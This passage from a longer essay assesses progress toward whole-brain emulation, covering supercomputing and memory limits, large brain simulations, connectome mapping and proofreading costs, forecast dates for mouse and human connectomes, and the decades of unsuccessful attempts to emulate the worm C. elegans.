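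The hardware for a spiking model already exists for someone with a much larger budget. El Capitan exceeds 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Clusters built for AI are faster, at least at lower precision. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a Google cluster from 2023 with a peak of over 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 H100s could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s. People who say that computers have "reached the power of the brain" usually mean single machines like these. They can be right even if the forecast dates for a $1 million budget have been missed or are still far away.

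### How much computing a brain needs

The amount of computing power required is much less certain than its price. Zanichelli and colleagues call it "radically uncertain", because nobody knows which biological details matter, and they quote the roadmap's range for a human brain as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. They work through two models. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs, gradually lose charge and fire when they cross a threshold. The more complex one gives each neuron five compartments and uses the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how ion channels open and close to produce a spike. The synapses in this model also weaken or strengthen briefly with use.

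A 2026 calculation from the data behind their report gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for simulating a human brain with the more complex model. The roadmap's figure for electrophysiology, 10²², is about 700 times higher, though both describe neurons in terms of currents and voltages. Most of the gap arises because the roadmap divides each neuron into around 10,000 compartments and the newer model uses only five. Updating synapses accounts for 98% of the newer model's computation, and each synapse takes only about eight operations per step.

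Zanichelli and colleagues think five-compartment neurons can probably capture the computation in a neuron's branches, but nobody has shown this, and they say highly detailed models might need hundreds of compartments. Their estimate also leaves out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), chemicals that adjust the activity of whole circuits, and long-term plasticity, so an emulation built this way could not form new memories. The lower figure is therefore the computing power needed for a less ambitious model, and it doesn't show that the roadmap's estimate was too high.

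The lower estimate still makes a large difference to the dates. At El Capitan's price and the commodity rate of improvement, $1 million would buy 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in about 2048, twenty years before the roadmap's commodity date for electrophysiology. A $1 billion project could afford that much around 2029. Even if 10²² FLOP/s is necessary, a project that size could afford it in the late 2040s, so the roadmap's conclusion that the hardware should be ready before mid-century is holding up. Forecasters who use the brain as a yardstick for AGI have to choose from a similarly wide range of estimates.

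### Memory and communication

In a large brain model, processors spend much of their time waiting for data, which all these calculations leave out. At each step, typically every tenth of a millisecond, a processor has to fetch the state of each synapse from memory, do a few operations on it and store the result. Any spikes bound for neurons on other chips then have to travel through the cables between the chips.

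Memory and the links between chips have improved much more slowly than processors. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the rate at which chips can read from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links 1.4-fold. Over 16 years, that compounds to about 6,600-fold for processing, 43-fold for memory and 15-fold for the links. Memory capacity has also lagged. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory.

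In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing speed to be a more serious problem than storage, and they listed raw computing power among the factors most likely to hold back large simulations. They estimated that a spiking model would need 8,000 terabytes of storage and an electrophysiological one 10,000, and that $1 million would buy either by 2019. El Capitan, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars, has about 5,400 terabytes of fast memory, less than either model needs. This doesn't directly test the 2019 storage date, because the roadmap used the price of ordinary memory, which is cheaper and slower. Sandberg and Bostrom did notice that storage capacity was growing faster than access speed, and they suggested spreading an emulation over many processors, each with its own memory, but their dates didn't account for the problem.

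Spreading the model across machines makes communication harder. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that sending spikes between machines is the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons. Their software reduces the traffic by giving each GPU a stand-in for every neuron on another GPU that connects to its own. When that neuron fires, it sends one message to the stand-in, which passes the spike on to all its targets on that GPU. With this method, a model of 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, still ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs.

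The brain's wiring is also awkward for supercomputers, which work best when every processor has a similar amount to do. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on a platform for simulating the human brain, describes the wiring as sparse, uneven and tightly coupled, so the software has to divide neurons among GPUs to balance the load and limit traffic between them.

An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, rather than 10,000 times a second. Cortical neurons fire at most about ten times a second on average, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this method could cut the computing needed by a few orders of magnitude. Intel's Hala Point, a system of chips designed to work this way, can hold 1.15 billion neurons. But the savings shrink in dense networks with a lot of activity, and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to adapt because their voltages change continuously.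 The method also doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the program has to store every synapse whether or not it is active.

In Asimov Press, Schons estimates that the simplest model would need about 20 GPUs for a mouse brain and 20,000 for a human one. The human model would also need one to three million gigabytes of memory. The GPUs would still spend most of their time moving data. Several companies own clusters of more than 20,000 GPUs, so the obstacle is now partly software and partly funding.

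### Simulations the size of a brain

For years, large brain simulations have prompted predictions of a full-scale one. In 2009, IBM researchers simulated a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses on a Blue Gene/P supercomputer and argued that real-time simulation of the human cortex would follow. *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex* calls this impossible on conventional supercomputers and cites an estimate that it would take about 10 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations.

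The Fudan University simulation matched the human brain's neuron count by giving up speed and realism. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports a spiking network with up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, run on 14,012 GPUs. At a few hundred watts each, these GPUs would draw several megawatts, far less than 10 gigawatts. But the model ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to simulate. Schons attributes most of the delay to communication between the GPUs.

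The model has about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The Fudan researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of a team member's brain, then adjusted the model until its activity resembled fMRI recordings, which track blood flow, from a person at rest and performing a task. *Digital Twin Brain* points out that this is more than earlier billion-neuron simulations attempted. But the resemblance is weak evidence about the wiring, because fMRI blends the activity of huge numbers of neurons and very different circuits could produce the same signal. Golosio and colleagues add that the software does not store information about individual synapses. A particular person's memories would probably depend on that information.

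The most detailed large simulation so far is a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. A team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo presented it in November 2025. It ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* explains that each neuron has many compartments, in which the model tracks ion flows and voltages. This level of detail is roughly the roadmap's level 5, but the model covers only about an eighth of the neurons in a mouse brain. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

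The University of Electro-Communications (2025) calls the model a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex" and suggests using it to watch damage from Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy spread through the network. Arkhipov was more cautious, telling GeekWire that being able to run such a simulation did not make the model "complete or accurate". He thought simulations on the scale of a monkey brain were now technically feasible, but said that making them biologically realistic would take far more experimental data and modelling.

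Press reports have also made a planned human-scale simulation sound closer than it is. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that researchers at Jülich in Germany had shown that a network with the human cortex's 20 billion neurons could run on JUPITER, Europe's new exascale supercomputer (one capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). That size is a projection in the paper by Golosio and colleagues, who include the project's leader, Markus Diesmann. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, and used 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. To estimate what larger networks would need, they had four GPUs build their share of one and measured the memory and time this took, without simulating any activity. The projection is plausible, and memory use in the real runs was fairly close to such estimates. But the network is wired at random, so even a successful full-size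 run would test the computer without teaching us much about the brain.

None of these models is an emulation, and a faster computer would not turn any of them into one. On a computer 120 times faster, the Fudan model would produce the same wrong results in less time. The models lack measurements of which neurons connect, how strongly, and how each one responds. Schons says the same shortage holds back models of much smaller animals, for which computers have long been fast enough. A single chip from the 1980s could simulate about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has.

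## Mapping the wiring of brains

Neuroscientists know how to collect wiring data better than any of the other missing data. They have mapped all the neurons of a worm and of several flies, but not the brain of any mammal. Imaging a whole mouse brain now depends mostly on funding. Correcting the errors made by the software that traces neurons through the images has been harder, because people did it by hand. AI tools have only recently begun to take over this work. Estimates of when the mouse brain will be mapped range from five years to more than fifteen, depending largely on how much the forecaster trusts those tools.

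### Imaging, tracing and proofreading

Technicians can image a brain by wearing it away layer by layer inside the microscope, instead of cutting it into slices first. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett et al., 2025) describes the use of this method on the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. An ion beam shaved off a few nanometres at a time, and a microscope imaged each fresh surface. Seven of these machines ran for 13 months and produced 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres across.

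A neural network then traced the cells. It starts from a point inside a neuron and spreads outwards, adding the neighbouring voxels it classifies as part of the same cell. It tends to wrongly split or merge neurons where a branch is very thin or the image is poor. Proofreaders spent an estimated 44 person-years fixing these mistakes. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour for each of the 166,691 neurons.

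Even a finished connectome contains errors. According to *Autoproof* (2025), a paper on automating proofreading, checking an entire reconstruction is impractical, so teams aim for a chosen level of completeness. Berg and colleagues are confident that they found essentially every traceable neuron. But only 40% of the synaptic connections their software detected have a proofread neuron at both ends, and the rest involve at least one loose fragment. About 18% of the software's detections are wrong, and it misses about 19% of real synaptic connections. These error rates are as good as those of earlier fly maps or better. Connected neurons in the map share about five synapses on average, so a missed synapse will more often make the link between two neurons look too weak than hide it altogether.

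### The maps so far

| Map | Published | Neurons | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 1986 | 302 | Whole nervous system, pieced together from several animals |
| Adult female fly | 2024 | 139,255 | Whole brain, proofread |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | 2025 | about 120,000 | Traced; only a small fraction proofread |
| Adult male fly | 2026 | 166,691 | Brain and nerve cord, proofread |
| Larval zebrafish | Expected in 2026 | about 100,000 | Imaged and traced; proofreading unfinished |

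Mapping the worm's wiring took more than ten years in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. Biologists have since mapped about ten more worms, of several ages and both sexes. Proofreading of the female fly's brain map began in 2019 on FlyWire, an online platform where scientists and trained volunteers correct the tracing, and the main paper appeared in October 2024. Modellers have already built simulations on that map. The male fly's map was published as a preprint in October 2025 and in a journal in September 2026, when Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* called it the largest brain map to date. Another 2026 fly map, described in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, still needed academic neurobiologists, teams of dedicated proofreaders and a community of citizen scientists.

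The mouse map comes from MICrONS, a project that recorded activity in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and then mapped the same tissue. By September 2024 its proofreaders had made 1,046,656 corrections. The project's main paper, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, explains that some cells are still more complete than others because different studies needed different neurons. A comparable piece of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, of which Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 as fully proofread.

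Few of these maps had a well-known target date, so it is hard to say whether connectomics projects tend to run late. The zebrafish map is an exception. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Max Schons wrote in Asimov Press that the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026, and that proofreading was the most laborious part. On 3 September 2026 Google Research still described its work on fish as ongoing, and no finished map seems to have appeared by early December, so the team will probably miss its target.

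In the male fly, proofreading took about six person-years for each year that one microscope ran. For a mouse, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that 20 microscopes would have to run for five years, or 100 microscope-years. Its *Scaling up connectomics* puts the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, or about 1,000 for each microscope-year. The comparison is rough because the microscopes differ. But it shows that anyone who expected the cost of a connectome to follow the cost of imaging would have been far too optimistic about mammals, because faster imaging only left proofreaders with more to correct.

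### Expansion microscopy and protein barcodes

Expansion microscopy replaces the electron microscope with a cheaper light microscope. Light microscopes cannot normally resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometres, so technicians soak the tissue in a polymer, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, that makes it swell. If the tissue expands twentyfold in each direction, details that were 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart. A mouse brain would swell from less than half a millilitre to about 3.5 litres.

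*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) estimates that this method gives similar resolution and speed to electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost. The method also lets researchers stain particular proteins, which supplies some of the chemical detail that electron microscopy misses. However, researchers have not yet demonstrated all these capabilities together. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, some groups have reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres in mouse cortex, and others have imaged whole mouse brains very quickly, but at lower resolution.

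Payne works at E11 Bio, whose barcoding method, PRISM, makes each neuron produce a random combination of protein tags. This combination gives the neuron its colour and serves as a code. If software loses a neuron at a gap, it can look for a fragment with the same code on the other side. If the code changes partway along a traced neuron, the software has probably merged two cells.

E11 Bio used 18 tags in a pilot study on part of a mouse's hippocampus. Each tag is either present or absent, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible codes. A mouse has about 70 million neurons. Giving each one its own code would take at least 27 tags, and even then there would be many duplicates if the codes were random. With 33 tags there would be 8.6 billion codes, and if all were equally likely, fewer than 1% of neurons would share one. Fewer tags might be enough in practice, since the codes mainly need to distinguish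 neurons that run close together. Payne expects to reach millions or billions of codes.

Barcodes are less obviously useful for uploading a person, because living neurons have to make the tags. E11 Bio uses genetic methods to get neurons to produce them. These methods are routine in laboratory mice, but using them in a human would be a serious medical procedure, and they wouldn't work on a brain donated after death.

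### Software that proofreads

PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in May 2025, works on ordinary greyscale images. It traces fragments of neurons, proposes ways to join them and scores whether each result looks like a real neuron, which it learned to judge from thousands of examples that people had already checked. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold and puts the proofreading rate at 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take roughly 3,300 person-years, which would still require a large workforce, but one that a project could hire.

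The figure comes from a sample of axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, in mouse cortex. The saving may be smaller for a whole brain, which contains many other tissues, and some slices will tear or stain badly. Other results still suggest that the progress is real. *Autoproof* describes software that would have found 90% of the useful merges in the male fly data for 20% of the effort. The software also joined 200,000 fragments without a person checking each one. *ConnectomeBench2* (2026) collects more than 716,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly data, and reports an AI model that makes such decisions as accurately as people do.

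Projects can also save work by stopping proofreading earlier. *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) tracks simple measures of the whole network as corrections accumulate. These measures settle predictably, so a team can estimate when further proofreading would no longer change its scientific conclusions. This helps most with questions about general patterns, but an emulation of one individual might need the details that such a team would leave uncorrected.

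These tools have not yet removed the bottleneck. In mid-2026 *ConnectomeBench2* still called proofreading "the rate-limiting step", and Martinez and colleagues described it as the dominant cost. Zanichelli and colleagues were more optimistic in 2025, writing that the latest methods had cut the cost of proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain to about the cost of imaging it. Both views can be right, because good results on a sample do not immediately change how large projects run, and nobody has yet used the new methods to finish a whole mammalian brain.

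### Why estimates for the mouse differ

The most widely quoted estimate for a mouse connectome comes from Wellcome's 2023 report, which gave $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for proofreading and up to 17 years for the whole project. Three years later, Schons described a way to do it in about five years for $100 million. The estimates conflict less than they appear to, because Wellcome priced the technology of 2023 and said the cost of proofreading had to fall, while Schons assumes that it will.

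The table applies the savings that Payne and Schons claim for the newer methods to Wellcome's costs, as Payne reproduces them.

| Step | Cost in 2023 | Newer method | Claimed saving | Cost after saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | Expansion microscopy | 10-fold | $20–30 million |
| Aligning and tracing | $800 million | More efficient software | 10- to 100-fold | $8–80 million |
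| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | PATHFINDER | about 80-fold | $88–263 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | | | $116–373 million |

So even if every claim holds, the total is somewhat above $100 million. Later in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars and that of subsequent ones in the tens of millions. The $100 million figure is best read as the optimistic end of the range.

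The actual cost may well be higher. The calculation assumes that PATHFINDER would work as well on images of expanded tissue as on the electron microscope images its developers tested. Barcodes might make up for any shortfall, but they save the same labour as PATHFINDER, so one cannot simply multiply the two savings. The table also leaves out storage. The raw images of a mouse brain would fill 500,000 to a million terabytes, and Payne says that keeping them in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. To stay cheap, a project would have to compress the images or discard them along the way. Zanichelli and colleagues cite methods that shrink the data up to 128-fold.

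Wellcome's starting figure may also be too low. It allows 100,000 person-years for 70 million neurons, or less than three hours each, whereas Schons estimates 40 hours or more for a complex mouse neuron and about $1,000 to proofread a typical rodent neuron. At $1,000 per neuron, proofreading the whole brain would cost $70 billion. Many mouse neurons are small and simple, which may explain part of the gap, but even an 80-fold saving would leave a cost of almost $900 million.

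Forecasts of the date also vary. In December 2024 Payne predicted a mouse connectome within five years, with barcode diversity and imaged volume each growing about tenfold a year. Wellcome recommended aiming for one in 10 to 15 years. *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a 2026 article from MIT's McGovern Institute, reports that researchers expect another 10 to 15 years.

| Who | When said | Time given | Date implied |
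|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | 2023 | 10–15 years | 2033–2038 |
| Payne | 2024 | 5 years | 2029 |
| Schons | 2026 | about 5 years | about 2031 |
| McGovern Institute | 2026 | 10–15 years | 2036–2041 |

None of these dates has passed. The two earliest come from people who want funders to pay for such work, and Schons's depends on money that nobody has committed for a whole mouse brain on that schedule. The later dates seem more likely because nobody had finished even 1% of a mouse brain by 2025, and a project that started today would still have to combine several methods that have only worked separately.

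The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has set more modest targets. Its BRAIN CONNECTS programme, launched in 2023, aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. The programme could meet both targets without completing that connectome. Google, one of the partners, compares the plan to the early Human Genome Project, when scientists spent years sequencing a small part of the genome while they improved their tools.

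The core of the work is a $33 million project led by the Harvard neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman, with $30 million from the NIH. Global Neurology Academy's *Human Brain Seems Impossible to Map. What If We Started With Mice?* says the team will begin with 10 cubic millimetres around the mouse hippocampus, 2–3% of the brain. In September 2025 this was still a target, and the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was one cubic millimetre. A year later Google Research called its mouse work ongoing. Scanning ten times as much tissue by 2028 looks achievable because imaging has scaled well, but proofreading it by then would be much harder.

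### Cost per neuron and the date for a human

When we can map a human brain depends mainly on how fast the cost per neuron falls. Schons estimates that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on small animals costs about $100 per neuron. A forecaster can turn this trend into a date by counting the tenfold falls still needed, as Sandberg and Bostrom did with computer prices.

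From 1986 to 2024, the cost of mapping each neuron fell 165-fold, or about tenfold every 17 years. Mapping a human connectome for roughly $1 billion would require a cost of about $0.01 per neuron, four tenfold falls from the 2024 cost of about $100. At the same rate, that would take 68 years, until 2092.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short summary of the State of Brain Emulation Report, shows costs heading towards about $1 per neuron by 2030. That would be two tenfold falls in six years, or one every three years. Compared with the slower trend, this would bring the projected date for mapping a human brain forward by 56 years, to 2036.

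Mammalian neurons are much larger than those of flies. Dividing brain volume by neuron count gives about 290 cubic micrometres of tissue per neuron in a fly, 6,300 in a mouse and 14,000 in a human. Mammalian neurons also have longer and more numerous branches, so the software has more chances to make errors. This is why proofreading one rodent neuron costs around $1,000, ten times the full cost of a neuron in a small animal. With $1,000 as the starting point, the cost in every calculation has to fall by a further factor of ten.

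| Goal | Cost needed per neuron | From $100, slow trend | From $100, fast trend | From $1,000, slow trend | From $1,000, fast trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse for about $1 billion | $10 | 2041 | 2027 | 2058 | 2030 |
| Human for about $100 billion | $1 | 2058 | 2030 | 2075 | 2033 |
| Human for about $1 billion | $0.01 | 2092 | 2036 | 2109 | 2039 |

The slow trend probably gives dates that are too late. It averages over decades in which people did most of the tracing or correcting, and it rests on rough estimates from only three animals, the worm, the fly and the zebrafish. But the fast trend is a poor guide beyond 2030. Most of the expected fall in cost comes from replacing human proofreaders, and a project can make that saving only once. After that, the cost depends on imaging, computing and storage, where there is no comparable amount of labour to replace.

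Imaging alone would make a human connectome cost far more than $1 billion. A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume of a mouse brain, so imaging it at Payne's price for expansion microscopy would cost $55–80 billion, or somewhat less than $1 per neuron. Reusing the microscopes would lower this, but the price would have to fall almost a hundredfold to reach $0.01 per neuron. Schons extrapolates to about $100 billion for a first human connectome at current equipment prices. Schons's optimistic budget for the first complete human emulation is only tens of billions, even though it covers much more than the wiring, so it depends on equipment getting considerably cheaper by the 2040s.

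Proofreading would also have to become almost fully automatic. At PATHFINDER's reported rate, proofreading a human brain would still take about nine million person-years. If a proofreader costs $25 an hour (the rate implied by $1,000 for 40 hours' work), $0.01 per neuron pays for about a second and a half of checking.

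## The worm: a complete wiring diagram without a working model

Many plans for brain emulation start with a small animal and move to larger ones as the tools improve. The obvious first candidate is *C. elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, and an ordinary computer can run a network of that size. Forty years later, nobody has emulated the worm. This is good evidence that a wiring diagram leaves out much of what a model needs, but weaker evidence about how long a human emulation will take.

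### Forty years of attempts

The first models covered only how the worm crawls. In the late 1990s, teams at the University of Oregon and in Japan published plans for more complete simulations, but neither got far. Hiroshima University's Virtual *C. elegans* project did better around 2004, with a simulated worm that reacted to a poke on the head. But it had a weakness that later models share. According to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, the team did not know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right reaction.

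By early 2011 the engineer Giovanni Idili and the neuroscientist Stephen Larson had founded OpenWorm, an open-source project to build a complete virtual worm. David Dalrymple, a researcher at MIT, was starting a parallel project called Nemaload. OpenWorm relied largely on data from dead worms, while Dalrymple wanted to study living ones with optogenetics, a technique that makes neurons respond to light.

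That year the programmer Jeff Kaufman (2011) reviewed the field on the online forum LessWrong, in *Looking At Progress On C. elegans*. He found three attempts at a complete simulation, all unfinished and partly filled in by guesswork, and concluded that human emulation was probably hundreds of years away. In the comments he explained the calculation. The worm had taken 25 years so far and might take ten more. A human might need 100 times as much innovation, but early successes might attract ten times the effort:

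(25 + 10) × 100 / 10 = 350 years

Kaufman admitted that the error bars were very wide and that the factor of 100 was only an intuition. But he meant the ten-year estimate for the worm, and later confirmed that he had expected a worm upload by about 2021.

Dalrymple replied that he expected to finish the worm in two to three years and would be "Extremely Surprised" if it was still unsolved in 2020. Asked for probabilities, he gave 76% for a complete functional simulation by June 2014 and 99.8% by the start of 2020. He put the chance that the worm was too hard to finish by then at 0.16%. He accepted that this was probably the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, but he kept the number. Another commenter, who thought new PhD students were usually too optimistic, gave 90% odds that there would be no worm emulation by 2015. There was none. Dalrymple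 abandoned Nemaload in 2012.

In 2014 some news sites reported that scientists had uploaded a worm's mind into a robot. Kaufman replied in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014) that the robot's builder seemed to have set every connection to +1 or −1, without using measurements from a real worm. A year later Larson told CNN that OpenWorm was "only 20 to 30 percent" of the way to its goal.

People still cite *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, which another LessWrong user posted in October 2021, as proof that uploading is going nowhere. The post is wrong that nobody recorded Dalrymple's odds on PredictionBook, a site for tracking forecasts. Somebody did, and users later judged both predictions wrong. Updates to the post include Dalrymple's remark that $1 million in seed money would have kept Nemaload going. The title is too strong. Nobody had a working emulation, but by 2021 researchers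 could identify almost every neuron in a living worm by its colour, which they could not do in 2011.

The most complete model so far, BAAIWorm, appeared in 2024. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it links a detailed brain model to a simulated body and environment, and the virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as real worms do. The model includes only 136 neurons. Its developers checked five of these against direct electrical recordings and inferred the properties of the rest from neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the connection strengths, which nobody has measured, until the network's activity had roughly the same pattern of correlations as activity recorded in real worms.

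The OpenWorm project is ongoing. In February 2026 it published a roadmap for expanding its current 302-neuron simulation into a complete organism of 959 cells, though most of the design documents listed in the roadmap were still drafts (OpenWorm, 2026).

| Who | When said | Prediction for the worm | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | 2011 | Complete simulation by June 2014 (76%) | Missed |
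| Dalrymple | 2011 | Complete simulation by January 2020 (99.8%) | Missed |
| Kaufman | 2011 | Upload by about 2021 | Missed |
| Surveyed neuroscientists | 2024 | Emulation by 2045 (median) | Not yet due |

### Why the wiring does not fix the behaviour

Dalrymple compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the components erased and only the wires left. It shows which neurons form synapses onto which others, but not directly whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, or how strongly. Kording and colleagues note that electron microscope images can reveal which chemical messenger a neuron uses, and that in some types of cell, larger synapses have predictably larger effects. These clues are not enough to set a model's parameters.

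A small example shows how much this matters. Kaufman describes a model in which a neuron fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose a touch sensor connects to a motor neuron both directly and through an interneuron, a neuron that links other neurons. Signals take one time step to cross each connection. Both of the sensor's connections have a weight of +1, and the interneuron fires one step after the sensor. The table varies only the interneuron's effect on the motor neuron and the motor neuron's threshold.

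| Weight from interneuron | Motor neuron's threshold | Response to a touch at steps 1–4 | Response to a tap at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | Fires at steps 2–6 | Fires at steps 2–3 |
| −1 | 0.5 | Fires at step 2 | Fires at step 2 |
| +1 | 1.5 | Fires at steps 3–5 | Does not fire |

Three circuits with the same connectome can respond differently to touch. If the interneuron is excitatory and has a low threshold, the animal keeps backing away for as long as something touches it. If the interneuron is inhibitory, the animal flinches once and stops. If the threshold is higher, the animal reacts only to touches longer than a tap.

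Real worm neurons are harder to model than this. Only a few seem to fire spikes. Most send graded signals, which grow or shrink continuously with the neuron's voltage, so a modeller needs a response curve for each neuron, not just a threshold.

Worm neurons also influence each other without synapses. They release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to neurons with no direct connection to the sender and act for seconds to hours. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors. In 2023 Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of signalling outside synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides.

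To fill these gaps, modellers can adjust the unknown values until the model behaves like a worm, as the Hiroshima and BAAIWorm teams did, but very different values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a sensor drives an interneuron with strength *a*, and the interneuron drives a muscle with strength *b*, so that each unit of input gives the muscle a signal of *a* × *b*. A worm with *a* = 1 and *b* = 4 and a worm with *a* = 4 and *b* = 1 both produce a signal of 4, and no amount of data from the sensor and muscle alone can distinguish them. Stimulating the interneuron directly would distinguish them, because each unit of stimulation would give the muscle a signal of 4 in the first worm and 1 in the second.

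Averaging the two worms would make the model worse, because *a* = *b* = 2.5 produces a signal of 6.25, which matches neither animal. The problem is practical, since researchers usually have to pool data from many worms. As many as 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, despite the species' reputation for uniform wiring.

Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) argue in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* that it is "essentially impossible" to estimate how neurons interact from behaviour, or even from the neurons' ongoing activity. In a simulated linear network of 100 neurons, recording for longer improved their predictions somewhat, but disturbing the neurons during the recording improved them far more. A linear network is much easier to work out than a real nervous system, but the result supports Dalrymple's original plan.

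### How much of a brain researchers can record

The best worm recordings cover about half of the nervous system. In one of the largest datasets, from 2023, Atanas and colleagues imaged about 60 freely crawling worms and followed around 150 neurons in the head. They took fewer than two images a second, for 16 minutes per worm. Haspel and colleagues say researchers can now record every neuron, and there have been demonstrations of whole-body imaging. But Zanichelli and colleagues found no large dataset that covered 90% of the neurons.

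A crawling worm bends constantly, so software has to track each neuron as it moves. The light needed for imaging also harms the animal, which limits researchers to a few hours of recording in its roughly two-week life. The usual method, calcium imaging, misses fast changes. Electrodes are far more precise, but in worms they record only a few neurons at a time, and the experimenter has to immobilise the worm and cut it open. Dyes and proteins that respond directly to voltage are still faint. Researchers have no good way to observe most neuropeptide signals.

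Larger brains are also harder to image because current optical methods can see only about 0.75 millimetres into living tissue, according to Asterisk. This leaves the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fly as the only standard laboratory animals whose whole brains researchers could hope to image while active. In zebrafish larvae, researchers have imaged about 80% of the brain, though too slowly to catch individual spikes. Brighter light would reach deeper but would also heat and damage the tissue.

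Electrodes do not have this depth limit, but they are improving slowly. Kording and colleagues report that the amount of data from electrical recordings doubles about every seven years. If the number of recorded neurons doubled at that rate from 5,000 today, it would take almost a century to reach the 70 million in a mouse.

Emulating a mammal will therefore probably depend on a system like the one Kording and colleagues propose, which would predict how neurons behave from images of dead tissue. The worm is useful for developing this method, which would carry over to larger brains even though the worm model itself would not. The method may still transfer imperfectly, because worms rely so heavily on graded signals and neuropeptides.

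Researchers can also train a neural network to predict a worm's activity from its past activity, without modeling its biology. Simeon and colleagues did this in 2024 with recordings from 284 worms, and their predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Based on how errors shrank as they added data, they estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Recording that many is feasible, but the resulting model would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

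### Teaching a worm and then uploading it

In 2014 Kaufman also proposed a test for a real upload, like the snail experiment described earlier but with two groups of animals. Researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and the other group in the opposite way. For example, one group might learn that a certain temperature means food, and the other that it does not. The researchers would then scan every worm and run each scan as a simulation. If the simulated worms responded the way the original worms had learned to, the scans must have captured the memory. Kaufman also wanted the simulated worms to be able to learn something new.

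The two groups make this a much better test than checking whether a virtual worm crawls convincingly. A generic worm model would predict the same response for every animal, so it would be wrong for about half of them. Random guessing would do no better, and would have about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten worms in a row right.

No existing model could pass this test. Kaufman pointed out that worms learn by changing the strength of their connections, while the simulations he reviewed kept those strengths fixed and did not take them from any particular worm. BAAIWorm does not copy an individual worm either. Worms that learned to respond to a smell have kept the memory after being frozen and revived, which suggests that the memory lies in lasting physical structure and does not depend on continuous activity. This does not show whether current scanning methods preserve and reveal that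 structure, and nobody has tried the full experiment.

### A hard problem or a neglected one

The delay may mean that the worm is much more complicated than its neuron count suggests, and that human brains will be harder still. Or it may mean that hardly anyone has tried properly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating any brain, and no institute is dedicated to emulating the worm. Haspel and colleagues credit OpenWorm with a big step in the right direction but say that nobody ran the experiments it needed and that "data was the limiting factor all along."

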